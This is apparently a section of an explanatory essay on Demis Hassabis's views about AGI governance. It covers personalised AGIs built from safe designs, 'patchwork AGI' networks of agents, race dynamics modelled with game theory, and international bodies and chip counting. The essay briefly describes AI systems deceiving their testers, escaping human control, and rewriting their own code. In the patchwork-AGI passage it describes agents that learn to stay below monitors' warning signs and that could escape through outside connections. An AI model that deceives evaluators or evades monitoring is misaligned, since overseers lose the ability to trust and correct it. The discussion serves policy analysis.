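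Hassabis has wanted one project and common safety rules, but he has rejected the idea of a single system for everyone. He has said less about who should own the systems.

### Many AGIs from a few safe designs

Hassabis gave his clearest answer in August 2024 on DeepMind's own podcast, in the episode *Unreasonably Effective AI with Demis Hassabis* (Podknife, 2024). He said that for AGI to benefit everybody, different people and countries would have personalised AIs rather than share a single system. Developers would first find designs that they could prove safe. This would take international cooperation, because some ways of building AGI were certainly safe and others were not. Once humanity had made it through that stage, he said, everyone could have their own AGI.

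Hassabis had described the same sequence at the TED conference earlier that year, in an interview that The Singju Post transcribed. He called building safe designs a "bottleneck" that humanity had to get through. After that, he said, many kinds of systems could flourish, "sharded off" the safe ones, ideally with mathematical or at least practical guarantees about what they would do.

Suppose researchers find an AI design that operators can always switch off. France could train one version on French law, and a hospital could train another on medical records. The two would know different things and behave differently, but operators could switch off both.

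For this to work, developers have to agree on which designs are safe, and someone must be able to check that a system uses one. Agreement was still far off in May 2026. In the Stanford conversation that McDowell published, Hassabis said that leading scientists definitely would not agree on even a short list of the checks AI needs, because the science isn't settled.

Checking is difficult too. In the August 2024 episode, Hassabis named deception as the dangerous ability he most wanted to test for, because a system that can deceive its testers makes their other tests unreliable. Personalised versions require more testing, since the training that adapts a model to a country or a hospital might also weaken its safeguards. A mathematical proof could cover every version if the adaptation did not change the proven part, but a "practical" guarantee based on testing one version gives much less assurance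 about the next.

The safe designs also have to come first. Chris Anderson, the head of TED, asked Hassabis what would stop a company that had fallen behind from letting its AI rewrite its own code to try to catch up over a weekend. Hassabis replied that "we must avoid that" and that laboratories needed to collaborate more as AGI came closer. He took comfort that most of the scientists involved knew each other well. That may help them share warnings, but it would not stop a chief executive who was about to lose the race from letting an AI rewrite its own code.

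Rivals would give up less under this plan than under the founders' single-lab plan. They can keep their own companies and researchers as long as they build on safe designs, and nobody has to trust one person with every AGI. But several laboratories would have to negotiate a design or have governments impose one, whereas a single laboratory could have chosen its own. The two plans can also be combined, if one project, such as Hassabis's "CERN for AI", builds the first AGI and many people use its descendants.

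It is unclear how much control people would get from having "their own" AGI. A country that runs a copy on its own computers has far more control than a customer whose account Google can change or close. In his interview with Fry, Legg compared the human brain, which uses about 20 watts, with a data centre that could use 200 megawatts (StationLM's transcript, *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg*, 2025). If the best systems need anything like that much power, most people will have to rent one instead of running it themselves.

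There is a case for several systems even if one would be perfectly safe. Hassabis told the journalist Steven Levy in 2025 that AI systems would carry some imprint of their designers' values and culture, according to Askhoma's *Demis Hassabis on the Future of Work in the Age of AI*. If everyone used the same system, a small group of designers would influence what people all over the world read and hear. Legg told Fry that there was no single human ethics, and that an AI would have to understand how expectations differ from place to place. Countries could still share safety rules. Two governments might both forbid an AGI to help anyone make a biological weapon, but want different answers to questions about religion.

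### Would the first to reach AGI keep its lead?

Having many AGIs would do little to spread power if the first one improved so quickly that the others no longer mattered. When Levy asked about this, Hassabis said it was unknown whether it would happen. In what researchers call a hard takeoff, an AGI rewrites itself very fast, so a lead of a few days "could suddenly become a chasm". If improvement is more gradual, he said, it would not matter much which of several developers reached AGI first.

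If AI improves fast enough, a company could stay only a few months behind the leader and still have a far weaker system. Suppose a system's capability doubles at regular intervals, and one laboratory is always three months ahead of another. If capability doubles every year, the leader's system is about 1.2 times as capable as its rival's. If it doubles every three months, the leader's system is twice as capable, and if it doubles every two weeks, about 90 times. Capability has no agreed unit, so these numbers are only an illustration.

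Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI* (2026) records a session at Davos on 20 January 2026 in which Hassabis and Dario Amodei discussed self-improvement. The moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes of The Economist, called it the crux of the winner-takes-all idea. Amodei expected a self-improvement loop to start with models that were good at coding and AI research. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, he thought AI might be 6 to 12 months away from doing most or all of a software engineer's work. He said making chips and training models would still take time, but guessed that progress would be faster than people imagined.

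Hassabis was more cautious about whether this loop could close without a human in it. He could see it working in coding and mathematics, where a computer can quickly check an answer. In the natural sciences, somebody may have to make a compound or run an experiment to find out whether a prediction is right. He also thought AI still couldn't come up with a good question or theory, which he considered much harder than solving an existing problem. Because he counts robotics as part of AGI, he expected physical hardware to limit how fast some systems could improve.

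He still said that AI was definitely not going to be a "normal technology". He also suggested that, in some fields, it might take AGI itself to close the loop. If he is right, a lead before AGI may not be worth much, but the first company to reach AGI could then start to pull away from its rivals. Their best hope of catching up would be the time taken by the slow parts of the process, such as building data centres and running experiments.

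In *DeepMind's Demis Hassabis on Why AGI is Bigger than the Industrial Revolution*, an April 2026 interview on the venture capital podcast 20VC, Hassabis said the gap between the three or four leading laboratories and the rest was starting to widen. He said this was because the leaders' coding and mathematics tools helped them build the next models, and because easy gains from existing ideas were running out, which favoured laboratories that could invent new ones.

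Only the first reason is a form of self-improvement. The second is an advantage in research, which a company can lose when its scientists leave. Hassabis also had an interest in telling investors that the leaders, including Google, were hard to catch. Google had slipped down Hill-Smith's ranking by August. A ranking gives only the order, so this doesn't disprove a widening gap, but it suggests that a company in the leading group in April could still fall out of it.

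### Who would share in the gains?

If only a few companies can build AGI, most countries will depend on them for it. Hassabis suggested in the April interview that pension funds could buy into all the big AI companies, and that perhaps every country should have a sovereign wealth fund that did so. Governments might also redistribute some of the gains, for example by providing infrastructure.

Shares would spread the profits but little of the control. A pension fund with a small stake in Alphabet receives its part of the earnings, but it can't decide what Gemini may do. Countries with little money to invest would also get little back, unless somebody gave them shares.

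Hassabis is also hopeful about access. At Stanford he said young people in India were enthusiastic about AI because it gave them tools they would once have had to go to Silicon Valley to get. This is a real benefit, but it lasts only as long as companies keep selling their best models to everyone.

Legg expects AGI to produce far more goods and services, so he worries more about how they will be distributed than about scarcity. He told Fry that most people now get their income by working, but that this system may fail once machines can do much of the labour. He said people need to think far more about what would replace it, though he did not propose a replacement. Even if every country had its own AGI, each would still have to decide how to share what its AGI produced with people who had no jobs.

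### An AGI made of many agents

In December 2025, five Google DeepMind researchers questioned the assumption, made so far in this section, that each AGI will be a single system. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) argues that general intelligence might first appear in a network of AI agents, none of which is an AGI by itself. The researchers call this a "patchwork AGI". Neither Hassabis nor Legg is an author, and the paper is a research proposal rather than company policy.

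They defined AGI as a system that can perform any task humans can routinely perform, which is close to Legg's minimal AGI. In their example, one agent takes an order for a financial report and divides up the work. A second searches for news and company filings, a third extracts the figures, and a fourth writes code to analyse the trends. The first agent then combines the results. The group can produce a report that none of its members could produce alone, and a large enough network might be able to do everything that people routinely do.

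The economic part of the argument is that the best model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses choose cheaper ones that are good enough, which creates demand for specialised agents. Common technical standards let agents built by different companies find and hire one another. The network could become generally intelligent gradually, or quite suddenly if someone introduced a better way of dividing up the work. It might also include people, who would do narrow tasks for the agents while the agents set the goals.

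Part of the case soon became dated. The researchers pointed out that no single model came close to having all the abilities AGI needs, but that was already in dispute nine months later, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. A single good agent with a search tool could also handle the financial report. The economic argument holds up better, because even if one model can do everything, people may still prefer to pay less for a specialist.

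A company can test its own model before release, but nobody launches a patchwork AGI, so there may be no clear moment when it arrives. The group's behaviour may also be hard to predict from tests of its members. Pricing programs, for instance, can learn to keep prices high without ever communicating, simply by watching the market. For this reason Tomašev and colleagues wanted safety work to cover the network as well as each agent. They proposed four layers of protection:

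- Market rules: agents would trade inside a sandbox, a controlled environment with guarded connections to the outside world. Each would have an identity tied to a legal owner, and would put down a deposit before a risky job and lose it for misconduct. Automatic circuit breakers would slow or stop trading if activity rose suspiciously fast.
- Standards for each agent: before it could join, an agent would have to resist attacks, behave as its makers intended and let authorised people stop it.
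- Monitoring: independent overseers would watch for sudden jumps in what groups of agents could do, and for tight clusters that might be turning into an "intelligence core". Some of the warning signs would stay secret, so that agents could not learn to keep just below them.
- Law: courts would need rules on who pays when a group of agents does harm, much as they can hold a company liable rather than its employees. Insurers would charge more for riskier agents, and regulators would stop any group from gathering too much computing power.

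They thought such a network might be easier to govern than a single AGI, because overseers can record what agents send each other more easily than they can interpret what happens inside one large model. This is plausible for a small market with slow transactions. In a large one, as the researchers acknowledged, agents could make more transactions than humans can check, and every useful connection to the outside world could also let an agent escape.

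The sandbox would not come about by itself, either. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), an earlier paper on the idea, described the default as agents taking part in the ordinary human economy. Somebody would have to build the separate market and persuade businesses to use it, even though its safety checks would make their agents slower and more expensive. Tomašev and colleagues hoped certified agents could command higher prices, but admitted that costs and risks are often hard to estimate in advance.

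Monitoring the network is also at an early stage. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) takes up the patchwork idea and proposes its own design for an economy of agents. The design monitors individual agents and pairs of agents for odd behaviour, but the paper concedes that it cannot detect an AGI emerging from the wider network.

### Is one AGI safer than many?

The more people who have an AGI, the more likely it is that one of them will misuse it. In an interview with Axios (2025), Hassabis asked how anyone could stop bad actors from using a general-purpose technology for harm, and said that useful agents would also be more powerful in the wrong hands. He was talking about open-source AI, which anyone can download and run. Once a company has released such a model, it can't cut off people who abuse it, as it could if the model ran only on the company's computers. In the August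 2024 podcast he suggested that laboratories might release only models about a year behind the best. By April 2026 he was saying that open models usually took only about six months to catch up.

Competition is another danger. At Davos, Hassabis said the technical problem of making AI safe was very tractable if the best minds had time to work on it together, but much harder if separate projects were racing each other. Legg has considered that global competition may make it impossible to stop the development of superintelligence. His answer is to build systems that reason carefully about ethics, so that their moral judgement improves along with their other abilities. That would help with each system, but the work on agent networks shows that a group of well-behaved systems can still do harm together.

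Having many AGIs also creates more chances for something to go wrong. If each of 1,000 AGIs had an independent 0.1% chance of a serious failure in a given year, the chance of at least one failure would be about 63%, compared with 0.1% for a single AGI. But the other 999 might be able to contain the one that failed, whereas nothing of similar ability could contain a single AGI. Nobody would be strong enough to resist the single AGI's owner either, which is the concentration of power that OpenAI's founders feared.

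The example assumes that the failures are independent, but under Hassabis's plan they might not be. If everyone's AGI descends from the same few safe designs, a flaw in one of those designs could affect millions of systems at once. The same could happen in a patchwork AGI whose agents are copies of one model.

Several separately developed designs with different owners, all subject to the same basic safety rules, would avoid the worst problems of both arrangements. Developing them would cost more than copying one design, and the rules would have to be strict about misuse, since a single catastrophic attack could do more damage than the other systems could prevent. Shared rules carry a similar risk to a shared design, because a test that misses a flaw will miss it in every system. Tomašev and colleagues wanted several independent bodies to oversee their market for agents. AGIs would need the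 same, with testers who don't all use the same methods.

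## Why does Hassabis say that racing is dangerous?

Hassabis objects to laboratories rushing one another to build AGI. Several laboratories could build it side by side without doing so. He was warning against the rush before ChatGPT came out, and he has added to his argument since.

### The warnings, 2022 to 2026

Hassabis gave an early warning in TIME's *DeepMind’s CEO Helped Take AI Mainstream. Now He’s Urging Caution* (2023), published on 12 January 2023. "I would advocate not moving fast and breaking things," he said, referring to an old Facebook motto that encouraged engineers to release a product first and fix it later. He compared some people in the field to experimenters who don't realise they are holding dangerous material. He was not reacting to the success of OpenAI's ChatGPT, because he gave the interview in November 2022, a few weeks before its release, according to Perrigo (2025)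 in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AGI and AI in the Military*.

DeepMind was already finding the advice hard to follow. Early in 2022 it had published Chinchilla, research which found that developers were training many of the best models inefficiently and explained how to get more out of the same computing power. Hassabis told TIME that DeepMind's internal ethics board had discussed whether publishing it would be unethical, since it might help less scrupulous companies. DeepMind went ahead, partly because "we weren't the only people to know". That may well have been true, but any laboratory can use the same reasoning to justify doing almost anything that a rival is about to do.

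In 2023 Hassabis also signed a much graver warning, a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. Leading scientists and the heads of the main AI laboratories signed it on 30 May, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The signatories to the Center's *Statement on AI Risk* include Manyika, Altman, Amodei and all three of DeepMind's founders. The sentence doesn't mention racing or propose any measures, which helps to explain how so many competitors could sign it. That October, Hassabis told an audience in Toronto that developers should use the scientific method rather than release things and fix them afterwards, according to the Public Policy Forum's *Demis Hassabis on AI at ‘a pivotal moment in human history’* (2023).

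By February 2025 Hassabis was blaming competition itself as well as careless people. During a summit in Paris, he said that the more AI became a race, the harder it would be to keep it safe, according to Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards*. He also said that any rules had to be international, or nations would compete with each other, and that the world's record on climate change did not make him hopeful.

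Two months later, when Perrigo asked what kept him up at night, Hassabis said it was cooperation in the final steps to AGI, between companies and researchers as well as between countries. He was most worried about two dangers: people who would use AI to do harm, and systems that might escape human control as they became more autonomous. He would not say how likely the second was. He concluded from the disagreement among eminent scientists that nobody knew enough to measure the risk, and he allowed that control might prove easier than the pessimists expected. His case against racing therefore doesn't depend on a high probability of disaster, because researchers need time to find out what the risk is, and a race takes that time away.

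Hassabis sounded more urgent in 2026. In April he told Fortune of a "gnawing feeling" that getting AGI safely over the line was "much bigger than the commercial race". On 22 May at Stanford he said that humanity had "little margin for error" over the next decade, according to The Stanford Daily's *Google DeepMind CEO warns AI is at “species-level transition”* (2026).

### The argument at Stanford

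The Stanford talk contains his fullest explanation of why a race is dangerous. In the transcript that McDowell published, it goes roughly like this:

1. There is a double race, between companies and between countries.
2. It takes longer to make a system safer than to put it out and see what happens.
3. A developer that skips the extra work therefore gains an advantage over those that do it.
4. This is true for every developer, so all of them are under pressure to skip it.
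5. As a result, AI advances faster than anyone's understanding of it.

The double race makes the problem harder to solve, because each race gives people a reason not to stop the other. American companies that might agree among themselves to slow down can cite competition from China as a reason not to. A government that might impose rules on its companies has to worry that they will lose to foreign ones.

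The third step is not always true. Some safety work pays for itself, since businesses prefer a model that doesn't leak their data, and Google learned from Bard that a public error can be expensive. But the disasters Hassabis has in mind are rare, and most of the damage would fall on people who are neither customers nor shareholders, so the market gives companies little reward for preventing such disasters.

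The race can't be the only cause of the gap in the fifth step either, since large neural networks are hard to understand however quickly they are developed. But a laboratory without competitors could wait for its researchers to understand them better.

### The prisoners' dilemma and an alternative

The table gives a numerical example of Hassabis's prisoners' dilemma with two laboratories, A and B. Each can be careful, testing a model properly before release, or fast, skipping much of the testing. The numbers show the value of each outcome to A and then to B, combining profit, prestige and the chance of disaster. The second column of numbers describes a similar-looking game with a different solution.

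| What the labs do | Prisoners' dilemma | Trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| A fast, B careful | 4, 1 | 3, 1 |
| A careful, B fast | 1, 4 | 1, 3 |
| Both fast | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

In the prisoners' dilemma, A does better by being fast whatever B does. If B is careful, A gets 4 for being fast and 3 for being careful. If B is fast, A gets 2 for being fast and 1 for being careful. B faces the same choice, so both are fast and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had been careful.

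Even if A is certain that B is testing properly, A still gains a point by rushing. Someone has to change the payoffs, for example by fining any laboratory that skips its tests. With a fine of 1.5 points, A would get only 2.5 for being fast against a careful B and 0.5 against a fast one, so it would do better to be careful in both cases. This requires an enforcer who can detect skipped tests and collect the fine.

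In the other game, A gets 4 for being careful alongside B and only 3 for rushing ahead, perhaps because its managers fear what a rushed model would do. If B is fast, A still prefers to be fast. There are now two stable outcomes, where both labs are careful or both are fast, and neither can gain by changing its behaviour alone. Katzke and Futerman (2024) call this a trust dilemma in *The Manhattan Trap*. Both labs can choose to be careful without the threat of fines if each has good enough evidence that the other will be careful too. With the numbers in the table, A should be careful if it thinks there is more than a 50% chance that B will be.

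Each side needs less evidence that the other is holding back if a race would be much worse than mutual restraint. In Katzke and Futerman's example about governments and superintelligence, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and its rival gets 0. With those payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than about an 11% chance that the other is doing the same. Such an agreement could survive even if inspectors missed a good deal.

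### Which game are the labs in?

In the answer where he spoke of a prisoners' dilemma, Hassabis also said that lab leaders all wanted to cooperate on safety and that nobody wanted a catastrophe. That fits either game, because in both columns of the table, both labs prefer mutual care to a race. Which game they are in depends on whether a lab would still rush if it knew that its rivals were being careful.

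Whether firms race depends largely on how dangerous the technology is, according to a model by Fudenberg and Koh (2026) in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to advance, from a complete pause to full speed. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research or society's preparedness, rises at a steady rate. Once the leading firm passes the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and the risk generally grows as the leader gets further ahead of the threshold. The firms race if the risk is low, and the leader waits for safety to catch up if it is high. At intermediate levels of risk, either pattern can be stable, much as in the trust dilemma.

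The firms in this model care only about their own profits. Leaders who also cared about everybody else would find it easier to hold back. But real companies disagree about the risk, and one reckless company is enough to make a cautious one race. Suppose A has the payoffs of the trust dilemma and B has those of the prisoners' dilemma. B will be fast whatever A does, so A's best reply is to be fast too, and each gets 2. Honest information about B would only give A more reason to be fast. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) makes the related point that even developers who are all trying to act responsibly will probably disagree about what is safe, and the least cautious of them may decide the outcome for everyone.

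Falling behind also seems to make people less careful. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Those who were behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option, and participants' choices also depended on their opponent's last move, not just on their own appetite for risk. A laboratory game differs greatly from a decision about a frontier model, where managers have lawyers, safety teams and a reputation to consider. But the result gives some support to Hassabis's view that the pressure comes from the situation and not only from careless individuals.

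The race between countries is harder to classify. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats it as a prisoners' dilemma. In its model, each state's security equals its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's, so a state that pauses while the other continues becomes less secure. But the formula leaves out the harm from an accident. A government that thought its own AI might destroy it would have to subtract something for that risk, and might then prefer to wait.

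*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) estimates how large that fear would have to be. If a state values winning the race at about one and a half times the present balance of power, and breaking an agreement first gives it at most a 75% chance of winning, then a 10% chance of catastrophe could be enough to keep both sides in the agreement. In a rough calculation that counts the present balance as 1, winning as 1.5, and losing or a catastrophe as 0, a 75% chance of winning is worth 1.125. That is slightly more than the value of staying in the agreement, and a catastrophe risk of about 11% cancels the difference. A state that valued winning at three times the present balance would have to believe the risk was much higher.

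Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, start with a prisoners' dilemma and then revise its payoffs. In the original version, each state gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. They lower the payoff for a mutual race from 2 to 1 because of the dangers. They also lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, since the winner might not be able to dominate a rival that was only slightly behind or could steal its model. Racing is then no longer better than holding back in every case. But it is still just as good if the rival holds back, and better if the rival races, so with these payoffs a state that was unsure about its rival would still race. Their better argument is that a state can influence its rival's choice, because a rival that sees it racing is more likely to race too.

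Hassabis's description is probably right for ordinary product releases, where the worst likely result is embarrassment or a lawsuit and a company can win real customers. If the leaders believe the statement they signed in 2023, the last steps before AGI should be closer to a trust dilemma, because a company gains little from a lead if it doesn't survive. But nobody can be sure that every leader believes the statement, so trustworthy information would help, but a company that rushes would also have to face some penalty.

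### *Racing to the Precipice*

Nick Bostrom helped to write an early mathematical model of such a race. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, assumed that the first AI would be extremely powerful, and asked how much safety each team would give up to build it. The set-up is simple:

- There are n teams. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
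- The team with the highest score, c − s, builds the first AI. Precautions therefore slow a team down.
- The winner's AI works with probability s. Otherwise there is a disaster.
- A team gets 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team's AI works, it gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

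In the simplest case no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it, so it gains εse/μ. But it might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and its AI would now be more dangerous, which costs it ε/n. It stops cutting when the gain equals the cost, at s = μ/(en). The probability of disaster is then:

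1 − μ/(en)

If μ is at least as large as en, the teams take full precautions and the risk is zero. A higher μ makes the race safer because skill then matters more than cutting corners.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ set to 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | Everyone's known |
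|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams make the race more dangerous throughout the table. They can make it safer when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams take risks then, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. At μ = 5 and e = 0.5, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. More recent work also links competition to haste. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a finding by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that when an industry splits into more firms, a fixed pool of resources shifts towards speed.

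Reducing the enmity between teams always makes the race safer. Halving it removes the danger completely for two teams that know nothing about anyone's capability. This fits the history of DeepMind and OpenAI fairly well, since OpenAI's founders thought a victory for Hassabis would be a disaster in itself. They would have had less reason to hurry if they had cared less about who won.

Armstrong and colleagues found, to their surprise, that the race is safest when nobody knows how capable anyone is. The leading team cuts its precautions to stay in front when it can see that the second team is close behind. Similarly, OpenAI hurried to release ChatGPT because of a false rumour about Anthropic.

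Fudenberg and Koh reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In their model, restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a while before deploying them, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. The results differ because teams in the older model choose their safety level once, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms watch each other and can change speed throughout. Frontier labs release new models every few months and react to each other's releases, so the newer model is closer to the labs' situation.

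The kind of information also matters. To solve a trust dilemma, a laboratory needs to know whether its rivals are being careful, but the information that does harm in the model in *Racing to the Precipice* is about how capable they are. Ideally, an outside tester would confirm that a laboratory had done its safety work without revealing how good its next model was. That would be difficult, because reporting that a model needed strict precautions also reveals that it is powerful.

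The older model also exaggerates the danger in some ways. It assumes that the first team to build AI wins everything, and that teams can't make agreements or face penalties. Its percentages are not forecasts for Google or OpenAI, but it does show that teams can run a very high risk of disaster without being stupid or malicious, even when each of them would much prefer to avoid one.

### The case for competition

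Competition also speeds up work, and Hassabis more or less admits this. His guess that a joint research project might have taken ten years longer implies that the race has brought AGI forward from about 2040 to about 2030. He also told *60 Minutes* that the field's recent success had attracted more attention, resources and talent, which were adding to "exponential progress", CBS News reported. He credited the field's success rather than rivalry, but much of the money came from companies trying to catch up with one another.

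Ten years is a long time for patients to wait, and Hassabis told Perrigo that society needed AI almost as it would need the cavalry. Specialised systems such as AlphaFold might have helped them in the meantime, but he can't know how many cures researchers would have found if the field had moved more slowly, or whether investors would have funded that slower work.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out another argument for speed before they reject racing. Safety researchers may need powerful models to study, because findings from weak ones may not apply to strong ones, and they may also need AI to help with the research. Google DeepMind's own safety plans rely partly on future AI systems to help people oversee other systems. Slowing AI down could therefore slow safety research too. But this argument supports building strong models more than it supports building them quickly, because researchers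 could also learn from a powerful model during a pause, and they would have longer to study it before the next one arrived.

Rivals can also keep each other in check, as OpenAI's founders hoped, and make it harder for one company to dominate. Katzke and Futerman warn that whoever controlled a superintelligence would find a coup much easier, so this check matters within a country too. But in *Racing to the Precipice*, a close contest tempts the leader to cut safety. Rivals don't make any of the companies more careful, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that racing encourages secrecy, which makes it harder for the public to judge what any of them is doing. Fudenberg and Koh note that government action to slow AI could mainly protect the companies already in front. Google is one of those companies, so Hassabis's calls for rules deserve some scrutiny.

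The hardest argument to answer is that a careful developer who slows down may hand the lead to a careless one. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one, with results the United States considers just as bad. A government concerned with its own survival would go ahead, even at a 10% risk to humanity. The example depends on the 20% staying fixed. If American restraint, backed by inspections, reduced the chance of a Chinese project to 5%, the same government would do better to wait.

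Amodei used this argument at Davos in January 2026. Hassabis had said that a slightly slower pace might be good, so that society could get things right, but would take coordination. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, Amodei replied that he would also like more time, but geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace and an agreement with them would be very hard to enforce. He wanted the United States to stop selling those adversaries advanced chips. He said that would leave a competition "between me and Demis", which he was very confident the two of them could work out.

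He may have been right about the two of them. But OpenAI, xAI and Meta were also building frontier models in the United States, and a ban on selling chips to China would not have stopped the American companies from racing one another.

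## What international bodies and minimum standards has he asked for?

Amodei doubted that anyone could enforce an agreement with China. Since October 2023, Hassabis has been suggesting international bodies that might try to enforce one. He spoke to The Guardian that month, a week before Britain hosted the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. He wanted to begin with a scientific panel like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Later, an equivalent of CERN, the European physics laboratory, could research AI safety. A body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, might one day audit AI systems. He admitted that none of these comparisons applied directly to AI.

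By early 2025 he wanted a different combination: a CERN for AGI, an agency like the IAEA to watch for unsafe projects, and a kind of technical United Nations where many countries would decide how to use the systems.

| Model | What it does now | What its counterpart would do for AI |
|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Reviews climate research for governments | Report on what AI can do and how dangerous it is |
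| CERN | Runs a physics laboratory that its member states share and pay for | Research safety, or build AGI jointly |
| IAEA | Inspects nuclear sites and keeps track of nuclear material | Look for unsafe AI projects |
| United Nations | Gives almost every country a voice | Decide how the world uses AGI |

The bodies would need each other. A joint laboratory could build AGI carefully, but it could not stop a careless company from building its own, so it would need inspectors. The inspectors would need rules to enforce, and countries would need somewhere to agree on them.

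Of the bodies Hassabis proposed, the one modeled on CERN grew the most in scope. In 2023 he wanted it to study safety, which companies could have supported while they kept building their own AI. By August 2024 he wanted it to take over the last few years of work on AGI, which would have required companies to give up the most valuable thing they hoped to make.

The scientific panel is the closest to existing. After Bletchley, governments backed an International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and in August 2025 the UN General Assembly agreed to set up its own scientific panel. But the IPCC takes five to seven years over each full assessment, and Hassabis said at Stanford that there was something new in AI every week. The climate precedent is also discouraging, because emissions kept rising for decades after the IPCC began publishing reports in 1990.

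### A CERN for AI

In the Stanford conversation that McDowell published, Hassabis said he would have preferred slower, joint work on AGI in a research facility, "perhaps like a CERN". The best scientists would have criticised each other's ideas and tested the systems rigorously. During the extra ten years or so, researchers would have used parts of the general work to make more specialised systems like AlphaFold. He called AlphaFold a hybrid because it uses many of the ideas behind general-purpose systems but applies them only to proteins.

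The weakness of Hassabis's slower path is that specialised systems depend on general research, so slowing that research would have delayed some of the ideas for new AlphaFolds. But researchers already have plenty of ideas they have not yet applied to science. Hassabis complained at Stanford that there should be 20 AlphaFolds by now, and he said at Davos in January 2026 that the industry was not putting enough of its effort into that kind of work. So the race has brought AGI closer without producing most of the scientific tools he had in mind. With funding, his slower path might have produced more of them by now.

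CERN's member states pay for it because physicists wanted machines that were too expensive for any one European country, and no company expected to make money from the particles they would find. The treaty that set it up rules out military work and requires the laboratory to make its results public. AI differs on every count:

- Companies already pay for frontier models and expect to sell them. Stargate, a joint venture between OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank, planned to put $100 billion into American data centres, which is more than 50 times what CERN spends in a year.
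- Governments want AI for their armed forces.
- If a joint laboratory published how to build AGI, careless developers could copy it. If it kept the method secret, it would have to guard against spies while employing scientists from rival countries.

Money would have been less of an obstacle in 2015, when AI research was far cheaper and there were few AI products to sell. By 2026 a joint laboratory would have had to persuade companies to hand over their best researchers, chips and secrets. At Davos, Zanny Minton Beddoes told Amodei that a CERN-like organisation was "a million years from where we are", according to the World Economic Forum's transcript.

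Other people use "CERN for AI" to mean different plans. Chatham House, a British foreign-policy institute, described an increasingly prominent proposal for an international research coalition as large and collaborative as CERN. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, uses the name for a project that would give Europe its own trustworthy AI, and cites American investments such as Stargate in support. That project might help European hospitals and manufacturers, but it would add another competitor, whereas Hassabis wants the existing ones to work together.

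In another interview at Davos, Hassabis told Emily Chang of Bloomberg that philosophers, social scientists and economists should join the technologists in the final steps, to work out what people want from AGI. Robert Wright's newsletter reported the exchange, and the blog post *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) reproduces it. These experts could improve the laboratory's decisions, but they would be unelected, so Hassabis would still need something like his technical United Nations.

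### What would AI inspectors count?

Nuclear inspections work because the material for a bomb is scarce, hard to make and possible to measure. The IAEA treats about 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for one weapon, and its inspectors check that amounts like that have not gone missing. A finished AI model is a computer file, so a thief can copy it and leave the original where inspectors expect to find it.

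The usual answer is to count computer chips. Sastry, Heim and colleagues argued for this in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Training a frontier model takes huge data centres, which are difficult to hide. Chips are physical goods, so sellers can refuse to supply them and inspectors can count them. Only a few companies can make the most advanced ones.

A count of chips would also tell inspectors roughly how fast someone could train a model. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips, each able to do 10^15 operations a second, and gets 40% of that speed in practice. Together they do:

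100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 operations a second

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The company would pass that threshold in about three days, but with only 1,000 of the same chips it would need about 290 days. If inspectors could find every group of more than 1,000 chips, anyone secretly training such a model in one place would need most of a year, giving the inspectors that long to catch them.

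The time would shrink as methods improved. If the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability halved every year, after three years the 1,000 chips could do the same job in about 36 days. Inspectors would have to keep lowering the threshold and looking for smaller groups of chips. A developer could also divide the training between several sites. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training one, so counting chips would do little to stop people using a dangerous model that someone had already stolen or published.

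Inspectors would also have to find out what the chips were being used for, because a company can train a dangerous model on the same chips it uses to answer customers' questions. Weapons-grade plutonium, by contrast, has few peaceful uses. Some researchers want to build monitoring into the chips themselves. Others propose concentrating most of the world's frontier computing power in a few monitored sites, where governments and an international agency could stop dangerous work. Governments would then have to trust the agency a great deal, because whoever could shut down those sites could also decide who had advanced AI.

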